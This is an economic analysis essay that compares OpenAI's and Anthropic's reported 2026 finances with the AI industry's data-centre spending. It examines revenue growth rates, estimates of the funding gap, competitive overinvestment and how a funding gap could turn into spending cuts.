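OpenAI and Anthropic have few older businesses to support them, so their accounts are a better test of whether AI is profitable. The quality of the evidence differs a lot between the two. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, so it has had to publish its finances in a prospectus (an S-1). OpenAI presented its figures to investors on 10 November, and the press then reported them.

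| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | nearly 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | +15% |
| Who stands behind the figures | investor documents and unnamed people | the company, in an unaudited public filing |

Three reports support OpenAI's revenue figure. *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, in The Information, cites one unnamed person. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* attributes the figure to several people who spoke to Bloomberg. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* relies on documents that The Wall Street Journal viewed. All three probably trace back to the same presentation, so they confirm what OpenAI told its investors but not that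 the figure was right.

Jin seems to have calculated the $10.9 billion loss from the adjusted margin, since 109% of $10 billion is $10.9 billion. Companies usually leave staff share awards out of adjusted figures, so the full loss may be larger. An operating loss also differs from cash burn, which also depends on what a company pays in advance and what it buys outright. The figures published in the press don't include OpenAI's cash flow.

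Annualised revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, deserves even more suspicion. OpenAI reported about $50 billion for the end of September. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, writes that this was $20 billion less than the company had told investors a month before. The higher figure was doubtful because $70 billion a year is $5.8 billion a month, so September would have had to bring in well over half of the quarter's $10 billion in revenue. An annualised $50 billion would require only $4.2 billion in September.

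Anthropic's prospectus shows that revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, while the operating loss grew from $3 billion to $8.1 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* (2026). The 2025 loss includes a $1.5 billion legal settlement. American securities rules require annual accounts in this kind of filing to be audited, so these are the most reliable figures available from an AI developer. Interim accounts usually don't get a full audit, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) describes the third-quarter figures as unaudited.

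Anthropic stopped burning cash in the first half of 2026. By Tully's account, its operations brought in $3.93 billion, which left about $3.45 billion after $482 million of capex. According to the filing, as quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used up only $9.4 billion since its founding.

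The same filing reports an $80.7 billion net loss for that half-year. About $72 billion of it is a charge arising mainly from convertible notes, which are loans from investors that convert into shares. When the company's value rises, the notes are worth more, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though the company pays out no cash.

*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's $974 million operating profit turned into a $567 million loss, which Anthropic blames mainly on computing power bought at short notice and at much higher prices. Anthropic also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity, and would have made an operating profit without those charges.

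Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing appears to have fallen from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.70 in the third. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts the nine-month increase in computing costs at $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a third-quarter bill of about $9.8 billion. Revenue per dollar was still far higher than in late 2025, when it was less than 70 cents.

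### Counting each dollar once

Suppose a bank pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Amazon $50 for computing. Together the two companies report $150 of revenue, but only $100 came from an outside customer. Costs can be double-counted too, because Amazon's capex and Anthropic's bill from Amazon both pay for the same machines. A count for the whole industry should compare what outside customers pay with the cost of building and running the machines, and leave out payments between the companies.

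Anthropic can have positive free cash flow in the same year that Amazon's turns negative because Anthropic mostly rents its chips. Its suppliers buy them, so much of the funding gap behind its models appears in the suppliers' accounts. Anthropic now plans to buy some chips itself and install them in data centres that others run.

The two developers' revenues aren't directly comparable. According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian-language report, Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic's method gives $100 in revenue and OpenAI's gives $80. Some of Anthropic's $7 billion lead comes from this difference, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

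A cloud company can also record revenue that began as its own cash, if it buys a developer's shares and the developer spends the proceeds on its servers. Amazon and Google both hold stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. This can't have inflated their revenue much so far, because Anthropic has spent little of its investors' money. It could matter more with a developer that loses a dollar for every dollar it earns.

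With those cautions, the industry's AI revenue can be roughly compared with its spending. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the quarter, or 13% of the more than $210 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent on capex. That leaves out everyone else who sells AI, including the cloud companies themselves. Cloud revenue at Amazon, Microsoft and Google was about $39 billion higher than a year earlier. Adding all of this growth gives $66 billion, or 31% of capex. That is probably too high, because some of the growth has nothing to do with AI and some comes from OpenAI and Anthropic paying for cloud services. But it also omits AI sales that the cloud companies already had a year ago, and whatever Meta gains from better-targeted advertising.

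Revenue covers 13% to 31% of spending, which at this rate of growth means it is about two to three and a half years behind, by the lag formula. That is a long delay when a chip lasts five years, but a boom that eventually pays for itself would have the same lag in its third or fourth year.

### Published estimates of the gap

The best-known estimate of the gap is *AI's $600B Question* (2024), by David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Cahn started with the chipmaker Nvidia's data-centre sales, then heading for about $150 billion a year. He doubled that to cover the rest of the data centre, including energy, and doubled it again because the companies that use the chips need a 50% margin, so the industry would need $600 billion in revenue. He assumed AI revenue of $100 billion, which was generous when OpenAI was earning about $3.4 billion a year, and this left a gap of $500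 billion.

Revenue has grown faster than Cahn's gap suggested it would. OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn about $108 billion a year, more than he assumed for the entire industry. An earlier version of his essay described the required revenue as a total over the chips' lifetime, so his $600 billion was not a yearly figure. Spread over five years, it comes to $120 billion a year. On that reading, the two companies' revenue nearly covers the build-out that worried him.

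The build-out continued after 2024. Cahn's figure implies about $300 billion of data-centre costs. Applying only his second doubling to the $828 billion planned for 2026 gives about $1.7 trillion of required lifetime revenue, or $330 billion a year over five years. He underestimated revenue and greatly underestimated spending, and so far the spending error has been larger in dollars.

In its *Technology Report 2025*, the consultancy Bain & Company expected the world to need about $500 billion of data-centre capex a year by 2030, and $2 trillion of yearly revenue to support it, based on the ratio of capex to revenue that cloud companies can sustain. Even counting the savings that AI might bring its customers, Bain expected an $800 billion shortfall. Spending passed Bain's 2030 level four years early. At Bain's ratio of $4 of revenue for every $1 of capex, $828 billion of capex would need $3.3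 trillion of revenue a year.

However, that ratio suits a mature business. If its spending did not grow, the data-centre owner in the earlier example would eventually need $158 a year after operating costs for every $100 of annual spending, because it would own many years' worth of machines and buildings that all had to earn a return. With spending growing 1.77-fold a year, it needs only $46. Bain's multiple makes sense for 2030 if growth has slowed by then, but it makes today's gap look several times too large.

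In November 2025 J.P. Morgan calculated that the industry would need about $650 billion of revenue a year, forever, to earn 10% on the AI investment the bank expected through 2030. That is $13 a year for every $100 of the roughly $5 trillion invested. By the formula above, this is about what buildings that last 15 years would need to earn, before any operating costs, and it seems to leave little for replacing chips. The bank's estimate may have been too low, because with the 60/40 split, $5 trillion of investment would need to earn just over $1 trillion a year after operating costs.

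More recently, the credit rating agency S&P Global has forecast that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX will have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and recover only around 2029, as 王 reports. An analyst whom AFP quotes on TechCentral.ie expects AI revenue to begin justifying the spending in 2027. The two forecasts are compatible because existing projects can be worth their cost while building new ones still takes more cash than the company brings in.

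### Off by a year

Amazon can survive a wait for AI revenue because it also earns money from retail and advertising. A developer that rents its computing power has to commit to purchases based on a forecast of its revenue a year or two ahead, and it owes the money even if the forecast proves too high. Amodei explained this danger in his conversation with Patel, and Fortune (2026) reported the remark.

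Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have had to order the computing power for $1 trillion in revenue well before he knew whether it was coming. He would also have had to commit to paying $1 trillion a year for five years. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". He said he would also go bankrupt if the growth came a year late, or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

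The lag formula shows why a one-year delay matters so much to him. If revenue grows tenfold a year but arrives a year late, it covers a tenth of the bill. At the growth rate of the cloud companies' spending, it would cover 56%. With only fivefold annual growth, Anthropic's revenue would reach $250 billion at the end of 2027, a quarter of what it owed. The faster a company expects to grow, the larger its shortfall if the forecast is wrong, so the developers with the most dramatic expectations about AI take the greatest financial risk if they spend as though those expectations were certain.

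Patel found this hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that AI systems equal to "a country of geniuses" may be only one to three years away. He thought that anyone who believed this should buy all the computing power on the market. Amodei replied that he is fairly confident about the technology but much less so about how quickly customers will pay for it. He thought the trillions in revenue might follow within a year or two of such systems, but allowed that it might take up to five. When Patel pointed out that a competitor might buy the trillion dollars' worth of computing power, Amodei answered that the competitor might go bankrupt first.

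Amodei's arithmetic doesn't depend on his motives, though he has reasons to sound prudent as the head of a company that raises money from investors. He also suggested that some rivals hadn't done the calculations. In another of his simplified examples, a developer pays $100 billion a year for computing, split evenly between research and serving customers, and takes in $150 billion in revenue. Its $50 billion profit disappears if demand is a third lower than expected. He thinks a developer's profit or loss in a given year mostly reflects whether it underestimated or overestimated demand.

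Anthropic's results since then illustrate both errors. It had to pay extra for computing at short notice in the third quarter, seemingly because it had bought too little at first. Revenue in that quarter was running at $68 billion a year, above the $56 billion that the tenfold path reaches at the end of September. But it grew 47% in the quarter, which is about 4.6-fold a year if sustained, slightly below the fivefold growth that Amodei said would ruin a company that had planned for tenfold. A single quarter doesn't establish a trend, and growth in the previous quarter was much higher, at 144%.

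Anthropic's spending commitments now total $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, and EconoTimes reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments outside that total. Seven contracts in the original filing came to $630 billion, and Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that by value. The cloud agreements run for seven to ten years. If all $895.4 billion were spread evenly over such a period, Anthropic would owe $90 billion to $128 billion a year, which is more than its current revenue. Its cash could cover about a year of those payments. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that Anthropic needs yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its commitments.

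## Whether steady capability gains keep investors paying

Anthropic can honour its contracts only if its revenue grows several-fold, and the companies building its data centres are making a similar bet. Many people who follow the industry think the bet is sound because AI systems have been improving steadily and each improvement gives customers something new to pay for. On this view, each round of spending produces the revenue and evidence needed to fund the next, so investors never spend huge sums without results.

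*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop. It reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026. Todd calls the loop a flywheel in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Revenue is his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game.

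A disappointing model wouldn't necessarily break the loop, because customers are still finding uses for the models they already have. You and Bye think revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while if progress stopped tomorrow. If progress instead stops in August 2027, and the two companies have passed $300 billion a year in revenue by then, You and Bye still expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually.

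Lenders don't always wait for revenue, either. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since put into it. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. But most of the $34.5 billion lent for chips relied on the chip company Broadcom at least as much as on capability gains bringing in revenue. Broadcom has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stops paying. The other $4.5 billion, or 13%, came from lenders without that protection, who wanted 8.5% interest.

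### Can revenue outgrow spending?

Almost any revenue growth can seem to support the argument that steady capability gains keep investors paying, so a stricter test is whether revenue grows at least as fast as spending. If each generation of models multiplies a developer's yearly spending by s and its yearly revenue by r, the share of spending that revenue covers changes by a factor of r/s. When s is larger than r, the developer depends more on outside money with each generation, even if its revenue is growing at a record pace.

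Two hypothetical developers each start by spending $10 billion a year and earning $5 billion. The first has s = 3 and r = 4, and the second has s = 4 and r = 3.

| Generation | Spending (s = 3) | Revenue (r = 4) | Gap | Spending (s = 4) | Revenue (r = 3) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| 2 | 90 | 80 | 10 | 160 | 45 | 115 |
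| 3 | 270 | 320 | −50 | 640 | 135 | 505 |

The first developer passes the test, but its gap doubles before it closes. When r is above s, the share of spending covered by revenue rises immediately, but the dollar gap shrinks only when (r − 1) × revenue is larger than (s − 1) × spending. The second developer ends up $505 billion short even though its revenue triples each time.

The number of generations until revenue catches up with spending is

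log(spending ÷ revenue) / log(r ÷ s)

which is 2.4 for the first developer. The second never gets there.

*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, an earlier essay, concluded that the public data couldn't settle whether AI companies' revenue was outgrowing their need for capital. More data is now available. Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In an earlier comparison, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year since it first reached an annualised $1 billion, though only sevenfold a year since July 2025. OpenAI's had grown 3.4-fold a year.

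Anthropic passes comfortably on those trends, although it failed in the third quarter of 2026, when its computing bill rose by nearly 80%, much faster than its revenue. OpenAI is close to the line, so small differences in growth can move its break-even date by years. Its costs that quarter were $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, excluding share awards. If all its costs grow threefold a year and its revenue grows 3.4-fold, it breaks even in about six years. If revenue grows 3.1-fold, roughly its pace in the year to August, breaking even takes more than twenty years. If revenue kept growing by nearly 50% a quarter, as it did in the latest one, it would take less than a year and a half.

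### Tenfold for every 15 points

Forecasting r requires linking AI capabilities to revenue. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that the leading developer's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The index combines each model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions and tasks, into one score. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes the method, item-response theory, which estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model together. Doing well on a hard benchmark is therefore stronger evidence of ability than doing well on an easy one. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, and warns that a score is meaningful only in comparison with others. In theory, a 10-point gain should be equally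 impressive anywhere on the scale.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so a 15-point gain would mean tasks about eight times as long. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

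The AI Futures Project wasn't trying to find out whether investors would get their money back. It wanted to predict when the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding, and it used revenue as one of three ways to get there. It fitted an exponential curve, so that

revenue = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀)/15)

where E is the index score and R₀ is the revenue at some starting score E₀. A steady 14 points a year would multiply revenue by 8.6 a year.

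Recent figures fit the curve quite well. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it was the larger developer, with annualised revenue of $13 billion. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic had taken the lead with a reported $65 billion, and the AI Futures Project put the best index score at 161. The leading developer's revenue had grown fivefold while the best score rose 11 points, which is equivalent to a tenfold increase for every 16 points.

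*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Epoch AI's data that index scores rise 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. The paper also assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more hardware, so a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 points. Combined with the first estimate, that 15 points bring ten times as much revenue, this implies that revenue is proportional to effective compute.

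That would be good for investors, because effective compute rises faster than spending. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year and algorithms get three times as efficient, r is 3.9 times s, and every developer passes the test, however fast it spends. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the loop from capabilities to revenue to training compute and back can sustain an acceleration even if AI does no research, provided the product of the loop's elasticities exceeds 1. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by 1%. These two estimates put the product almost exactly at 1.

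Real developers' r/s falls well short of 3.9. Epoch AI's growth rates imply about 2.5 at best for Anthropic and about 1.1 for OpenAI.

One reason is that the curve tracks whichever developer is in the lead. OpenAI's revenue grew only about threefold over the same 11 points, or about tenfold for every 22. Some of the apparent revenue gain from capability is Anthropic winning customers from OpenAI, which doesn't increase the industry's total revenue. Anthropic also counts a larger share of its sales through cloud partners as revenue than OpenAI does.

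The curve also leaves out Nvidia's chip sales and the companies that own most of the machines. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the frontier developers. An investor in the whole build-out wants to know whether the cloud companies' revenue is growing faster than their capex. In the third quarter, Alphabet's cloud revenue grew faster than the largest companies' combined capex, but Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud revenue didn't. The cloud companies' AI sales are probably growing faster than the rest of their cloud business, but the companies don't publish comparable figures.

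The capability index and revenue have both been rising for years, so a curve relating them will fit well whatever caused the revenue growth. Adoption was also spreading over the same period. If revenue would have tripled without new models because more customers were adopting the old ones, the curve overstates the effect of capability on revenue, and the growth from adoption will fade as fewer customers are left to adopt them.

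Developers have also been using more of their computing power to serve customers and earning more from each machine. *Here's an argument for short timelines that I take seriously* points out that for Anthropic's revenue to grow tenfold in a year, the company would have to earn more per unit of computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a developer's computing power grows at that rate and its revenue grows tenfold a year, each unit has to bring in about three times as much revenue each year. The AI Futures Project's curve leaves out margins and the share of compute that serves customers, so the project allows for them by using median revenue growth of five- to sevenfold a year. At its assumed 15 points a year, that equals tenfold revenue growth for every 18 to 21 points.

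A single score may also be the wrong measure. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Models could improve quickly at coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, without becoming much more useful to an insurance company. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) compared twelve benchmarks, four of which test economically useful work. Several separate factors predicted scores on those four better than one general index did, but the general index did better under a different type of statistical model.

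### What customers get out of it

Even if AI improves steadily, its revenue can grow in bursts. You and Bye point to the launch of ChatGPT, which raised OpenAI's annual revenue from at most tens of millions of dollars to $1 billion. Growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. They date another burst to late 2025, when Anthropic's Opus 4.5 made coding agents good enough for much wider use. They suggest that revenue growth may be a stack of S-curves, each of which starts when AI crosses some threshold and flattens as customers finish adopting what it can now do. If the current curve flattens in one year and the next threshold is two years away, investors will see a year of slow revenue growth even though AI is still improving steadily.

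The thresholds exist partly because customers buy finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but raised software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports. The extra releases didn't bring a matching rise in downloads either. A release also needs somebody to decide what to build, test it and fix what breaks. If a share f of the work is coding, and coding becomes 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same, total output rises by a factor of

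1 / ((1 − f) + f/2.8)

A 30% rise in releases corresponds to coding being about 36% of the work. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56%. The larger gain has to wait until AI can do the other 64% too. In the meantime, an investor watching sales could easily conclude that better coding models have stopped paying off.

The same arithmetic is also a reason to keep investing, since it implies that value will jump once AI can do the whole job. But nobody knows how long that will take, and loans may come due first.

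Profits show a similar lag. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years.

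Adoption isn't growing fast either. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, measured by the same Census Bureau question. That share grew by about a fifth, while OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 3.5-fold over a similar length of time.

Customers are paying anyway. If the Census figure is a fair guide to the number of customers, spending per customer nearly tripled. The comparison is crude, because the Census counts large and small firms equally and leaves out consumers and foreign customers. But a company that buys three times as much of something has usually found it useful. None of the 180 executives in the PYMNTS survey planned to cut their AI budget. Profits often lag because a company has to reorganise its work before a new tool raises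 profits.

That answer is enough to dismiss the idea that nobody wants AI, but most of the growth may come from a fairly small group of heavy users. If it does, and many of them can't yet find the benefit in their accounts, their finance departments could cut a lot of AI companies' revenue in a single budget round. The benefits may take longer to appear, or these customers may be wrong to expect them. The current evidence fits both possibilities, and this is probably the biggest uncertainty in the argument.

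### Who keeps the gains

AI can be very valuable to customers and still earn little for the company that trained it. Suppose a model saves a customer $100 on a task and costs $5 to run. If two developers offer equally good models, each can undercut the other until the price is close to $5. If the next generation saves the customer $200, the price still ends up near $5, and the developers gain only if customers buy many more tasks.

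Todd estimates that Anthropic's coding tools can do a task for $0.30 that would take a human an hour and cost $30. If so, the developer collects one cent for each dollar of labour it replaces. That gap could leave a lot of room to raise prices, and Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people wanted far more money to give up chatbots than AI companies earn from them. But Todd also notes that fierce competition from open models tends to keep prices below what the tools are worth to users.

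Anyone can download and run an open model, so its developer can't charge much for it. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on the Epoch index. A closed developer therefore has about four months to charge for new abilities before people can get them from an open model.

Customers still seem willing to pay a lot for those four months. China's six leading AI firms, several of which publish strong open models, earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's summary of its research. A bank that has built its software around one developer's model may not want to switch, and a small advantage in reliability matters when an agent works for hours without supervision.

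Scarce computing power has helped too. A rival can't take many customers with lower prices if it has no spare machines to serve them. The price of renting computing power had been falling by around 30% a year, but Todd found in spring 2026 that it had risen 30% in four months. However, developers also have to rent machines, and expensive short-notice computing contributed to Anthropic's third-quarter loss. If the build-out goes to plan, it will relieve the shortage and remove some of this protection just as the bills for the new data centres arrive.

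Open models make it dangerous for a developer to stop spending. If it skips a generation, it loses revenue, because within months customers could get an equally good open model for much less. Part of its spending on the next model therefore only retains existing customers, and that part doesn't raise r above 1.

### Fear of falling behind

Companies may keep investing even when r is too low, because buying too little computing power looks worse than buying too much. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes how buying too much hurts a developer's margins, while a shortage sends its customers to a rival. Anthropic's customers were running into usage limits and outages at the time.

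Suppose two developers compete for customers who will pay $100 billion in total. If each spends $40 billion, they split the market and each makes a $10 billion profit. If one raises its spending to $60 billion, it gets a better model and 80% of the market.

| | Rival spends $40 billion | Rival spends $60 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Spend $40 billion | profit of $10 billion | loss of $20 billion |
| Spend $60 billion | profit of $20 billion | loss of $10 billion |

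Spending $60 billion is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both therefore do it, and both lose $10 billion. Neither wants to be the first to cut back, so spending stays high even though the industry is losing money.

This makes a stall less likely in the short run, which can last for years for companies with other profits. Meta can decide that being left behind in AI is worse than a few years of poor returns. But rivalry sustains spending by raising s, without raising r. The two developers in the table together earn $100 billion, the same as they would have earned at the lower level of spending. Someone has to cover their losses, and lenders have no reason to fear losing the race. Rivalry can also deepen a cutback, because if one developer runs out of money and spends less, the other is under less pressure and can spend less too.

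### Good news that isn't good enough

Investors fund AI based on what they expect it to earn, so steady capability gains keep them investing only if capabilities and revenue grow about as fast as they expected.

Suppose a developer believes the 15-point rule, sees the index rising by 14 points a year, and orders enough computing power for revenue to grow 8.6-fold. The index rises by 14 points as expected, but revenue grows at a rate of tenfold for every 22 points, as OpenAI's did. Revenue therefore grows 4.3-fold, reaching only half of what the developer planned for. After a second identical year, revenue is a quarter of the plan, even though AI progress hasn't slowed. The developer is then in the position that Amodei said would bankrupt Anthropic.

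In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) use capex to estimate how much growth the big technology companies expect. They assume that the companies invest until the last dollar only just breaks even. Under that assumption, the paper's projection of $1.09 trillion in capex for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle in 2027 makes sense only if the AI sector's productivity jumps by a factor of about 2.7. Even with no further jumps, this adds about 5 percentage points to economic growth by 2030, while the executives in the survey expected AI to add 0.8% to their firms' output over three years. The companies selling AI seem to be planning for much larger gains than their customers expect, although the figures cover different periods and measure different things, and executives who have barely used AI may be poor forecasters.

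So far, fast revenue growth hasn't stopped investors from worrying. CBS News' *Big Tech is all in on AI* reports that the Nasdaq Composite fell by nearly 3% in a week in June 2026 over doubts that revenue from AI would justify its cost. Anthropic's annualised revenue was growing quickly at the time, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion at the end of July. The fall was small and didn't lead to budget cuts, but investors were evidently comparing revenue with what they had already spent.

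It is also unclear how long such growth can last. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found few companies whose revenue had passed $10 billion at close to OpenAI's speed. Of the four it discusses (Moderna, Cheniere Energy, Uber and Google), only Google went on to reach $100 billion, and the other three hadn't passed $40 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have both already passed $40 billion on an annualised basis. You and Bye see signs that growth slowed during 2026, although they caution against reading much into imprecise figures.

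Steady progress lowers the risk of a stall. AI is less likely to stop improving while the data centres are half built, and new models every few months give investors regular chances to correct their expectations before the errors get large. Small corrections cost little if a company can adjust its orders just as often. But Anthropic's cloud agreements run for seven to ten years, so it has to get the growth rate roughly right long before the evidence is available.

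## How a funding gap becomes a cut in spending

A funding gap can last for years, as long as some shareholder or lender still expects the missing revenue to arrive and is willing to wait. It becomes a cut in spending through a chain of its own:

investors revise their beliefs → capital gets more expensive → weaker borrowers lose access to it → orders fall → suppliers' revenue falls

When investors' expectations fall, they pay less for a company's shares, so the company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. If it raises $50 billion at a valuation of $500 billion, including the new money, it sells a tenth of the company, but at a valuation of $250 billion it has to sell a fifth.

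Lenders ask for more interest, so a data centre has to earn more. The table below shows the required income, calculated with the earlier formula for the same mix of chips and buildings.

| Yearly return that funders want | Needed from the chips | Needed from buildings and power | Total per $100, after operating costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $13.9 | $3.9 | $17.7 |
| 10% | $15.8 | $5.3 | $21.1 |
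| 18% | $19.2 | $7.9 | $27.0 |

An owner who pays 18% for financing needs 53% more income from the same data centre than one who pays 5%. A builder whose customers pay well can afford this, but lenders' doubts about repayment are a bigger problem. Charging a higher interest rate doesn't resolve those doubts, because it makes default more likely, so beyond some point lenders refuse to lend.

Orders can then fall even at companies that are still expanding. Suppose a cloud company owned 67 machines last year, owns 100 now, and loses a quarter of its machines to wear each year. To get from 67 to 100, it bought 50. If it now wants only 10% more machines, it needs 25 replacements and 10 additions, so it buys 35, and its supplier's sales to it fall by 30%.

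The supplier's lower revenue makes funding even harder to raise. Its shares fall, other investors become nervous, and it has less money to invest in its own customers, as chipmakers have been doing. Lower AI investment also weakens the wider economy, which would reduce the advertising and retail profits that fill much of the funding gap. Wachter and Wachter cite a figure that attributes about a fifth of America's 2.2% economic growth in the year to the end of 2025 to AI investment.

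### A race between building and learning

Optimistic investors can keep a funding gap open for a long time because they pay for construction, and the finished machines may partly justify their optimism. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models this as a race between companies building and investors learning that they were too optimistic.

The economy in the model can settle at either a low or a high level of AI capital. AI machines do work that people would otherwise do, so the income from that work goes to the machines' owners. As owners get richer, they want to save more, so they accept a lower return. A large stock of machines can therefore last, because its owners are rich enough to keep replacing the machines at a modest return. If the stock is below a certain threshold, the owners are poorer and want a higher return than the machines pay, so the stock shrinks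 back to the low level.

The capital stock grows each year at the rate

ψ log q − δ

where q is the market value of installed machines divided by the cost of replacing them, δ is the share that wears out each year, and ψ measures how strongly investment responds to market value. When q is high, companies build faster than machines wear out. When q drops far enough, they don't replace everything they lose.

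Investors who price everything correctly never get from the low level to the high one, although the high one would make them richer. To cross the threshold, they have to overestimate the return on AI for a while. The overestimate raises q, which pays for building. But investors also see their actual returns, which don't confirm the belief, and so the overestimate x fades:

x(t) = x₀ / (1 + h₀t)

Here x₀ is the initial overestimate and h₀ is the speed of learning, so the overestimate halves after 1/h₀ years. The overestimate needed to keep the boom going also shrinks once companies start deploying AI, because each new machine brings the economy closer to the threshold where the boom can continue without an overestimate.

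In the following made-up example, investors initially overestimate the yearly return by 6 percentage points, and the overestimate they need falls to zero over eight years.

| Overestimate, in percentage points | Start | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to keep the boom going | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Slow learning (h₀ = 0.1) | 6 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Fast learning (h₀ = 1) | 6 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

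The slow learners cross the threshold, but the fast learners have too little optimism left by Year 2, so the market value of the machines drops at once and the stock wears down to its starting level. The example understates the fast learners' difficulty, because weaker optimism would also slow the building. Caballero shows that above a certain speed of learning, no feasible amount of initial optimism is enough.

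AI share prices could crash whether or not the boom succeeds. In the successful case, valuations fall to a level at which the machines are still worth replacing, so the boom leaves behind a larger capital stock, although the people who financed it at peak prices may do badly.

Caballero's numbers are illustrative, so nobody can use the model to work out which side of the threshold the world is on or how many years it has. The model also assumes that how fast investors learn what AI earns doesn't depend on how fast companies build. In practice, investors learn this mostly by watching companies build data centres and try to sell what they produce, so if companies build faster during an unfounded boom, investors will probably discover sooner that it is unfounded. Finally, everybody in the model holds the same belief and nobody borrows, whereas a real boom can end earlier because one group of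 lenders loses faith before everybody else.

### What the budgets take for granted

The companies' budgets suggest roughly how optimistic they are. Wachter and Wachter start with the $155 billion of capex that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle reported for 2022, before the boom. They assume that a quarter of the companies' machines wear out each year and that the $155 billion only replaced those, which implies a stock worth $620 billion. The five companies' capex from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, including forecasts for the last two years.

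If AI became m times as productive just before 2024, the companies would want m times as many machines. Their spending over the four years, in billions of dollars, would be

620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25m)

The three terms cover one year's wear on the old stock, the expansion, and three years' wear on the larger stock. Setting their sum equal to 2,452 gives m = 2.69, the 2.7-fold jump mentioned earlier. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may believe in a jump that hasn't happened.

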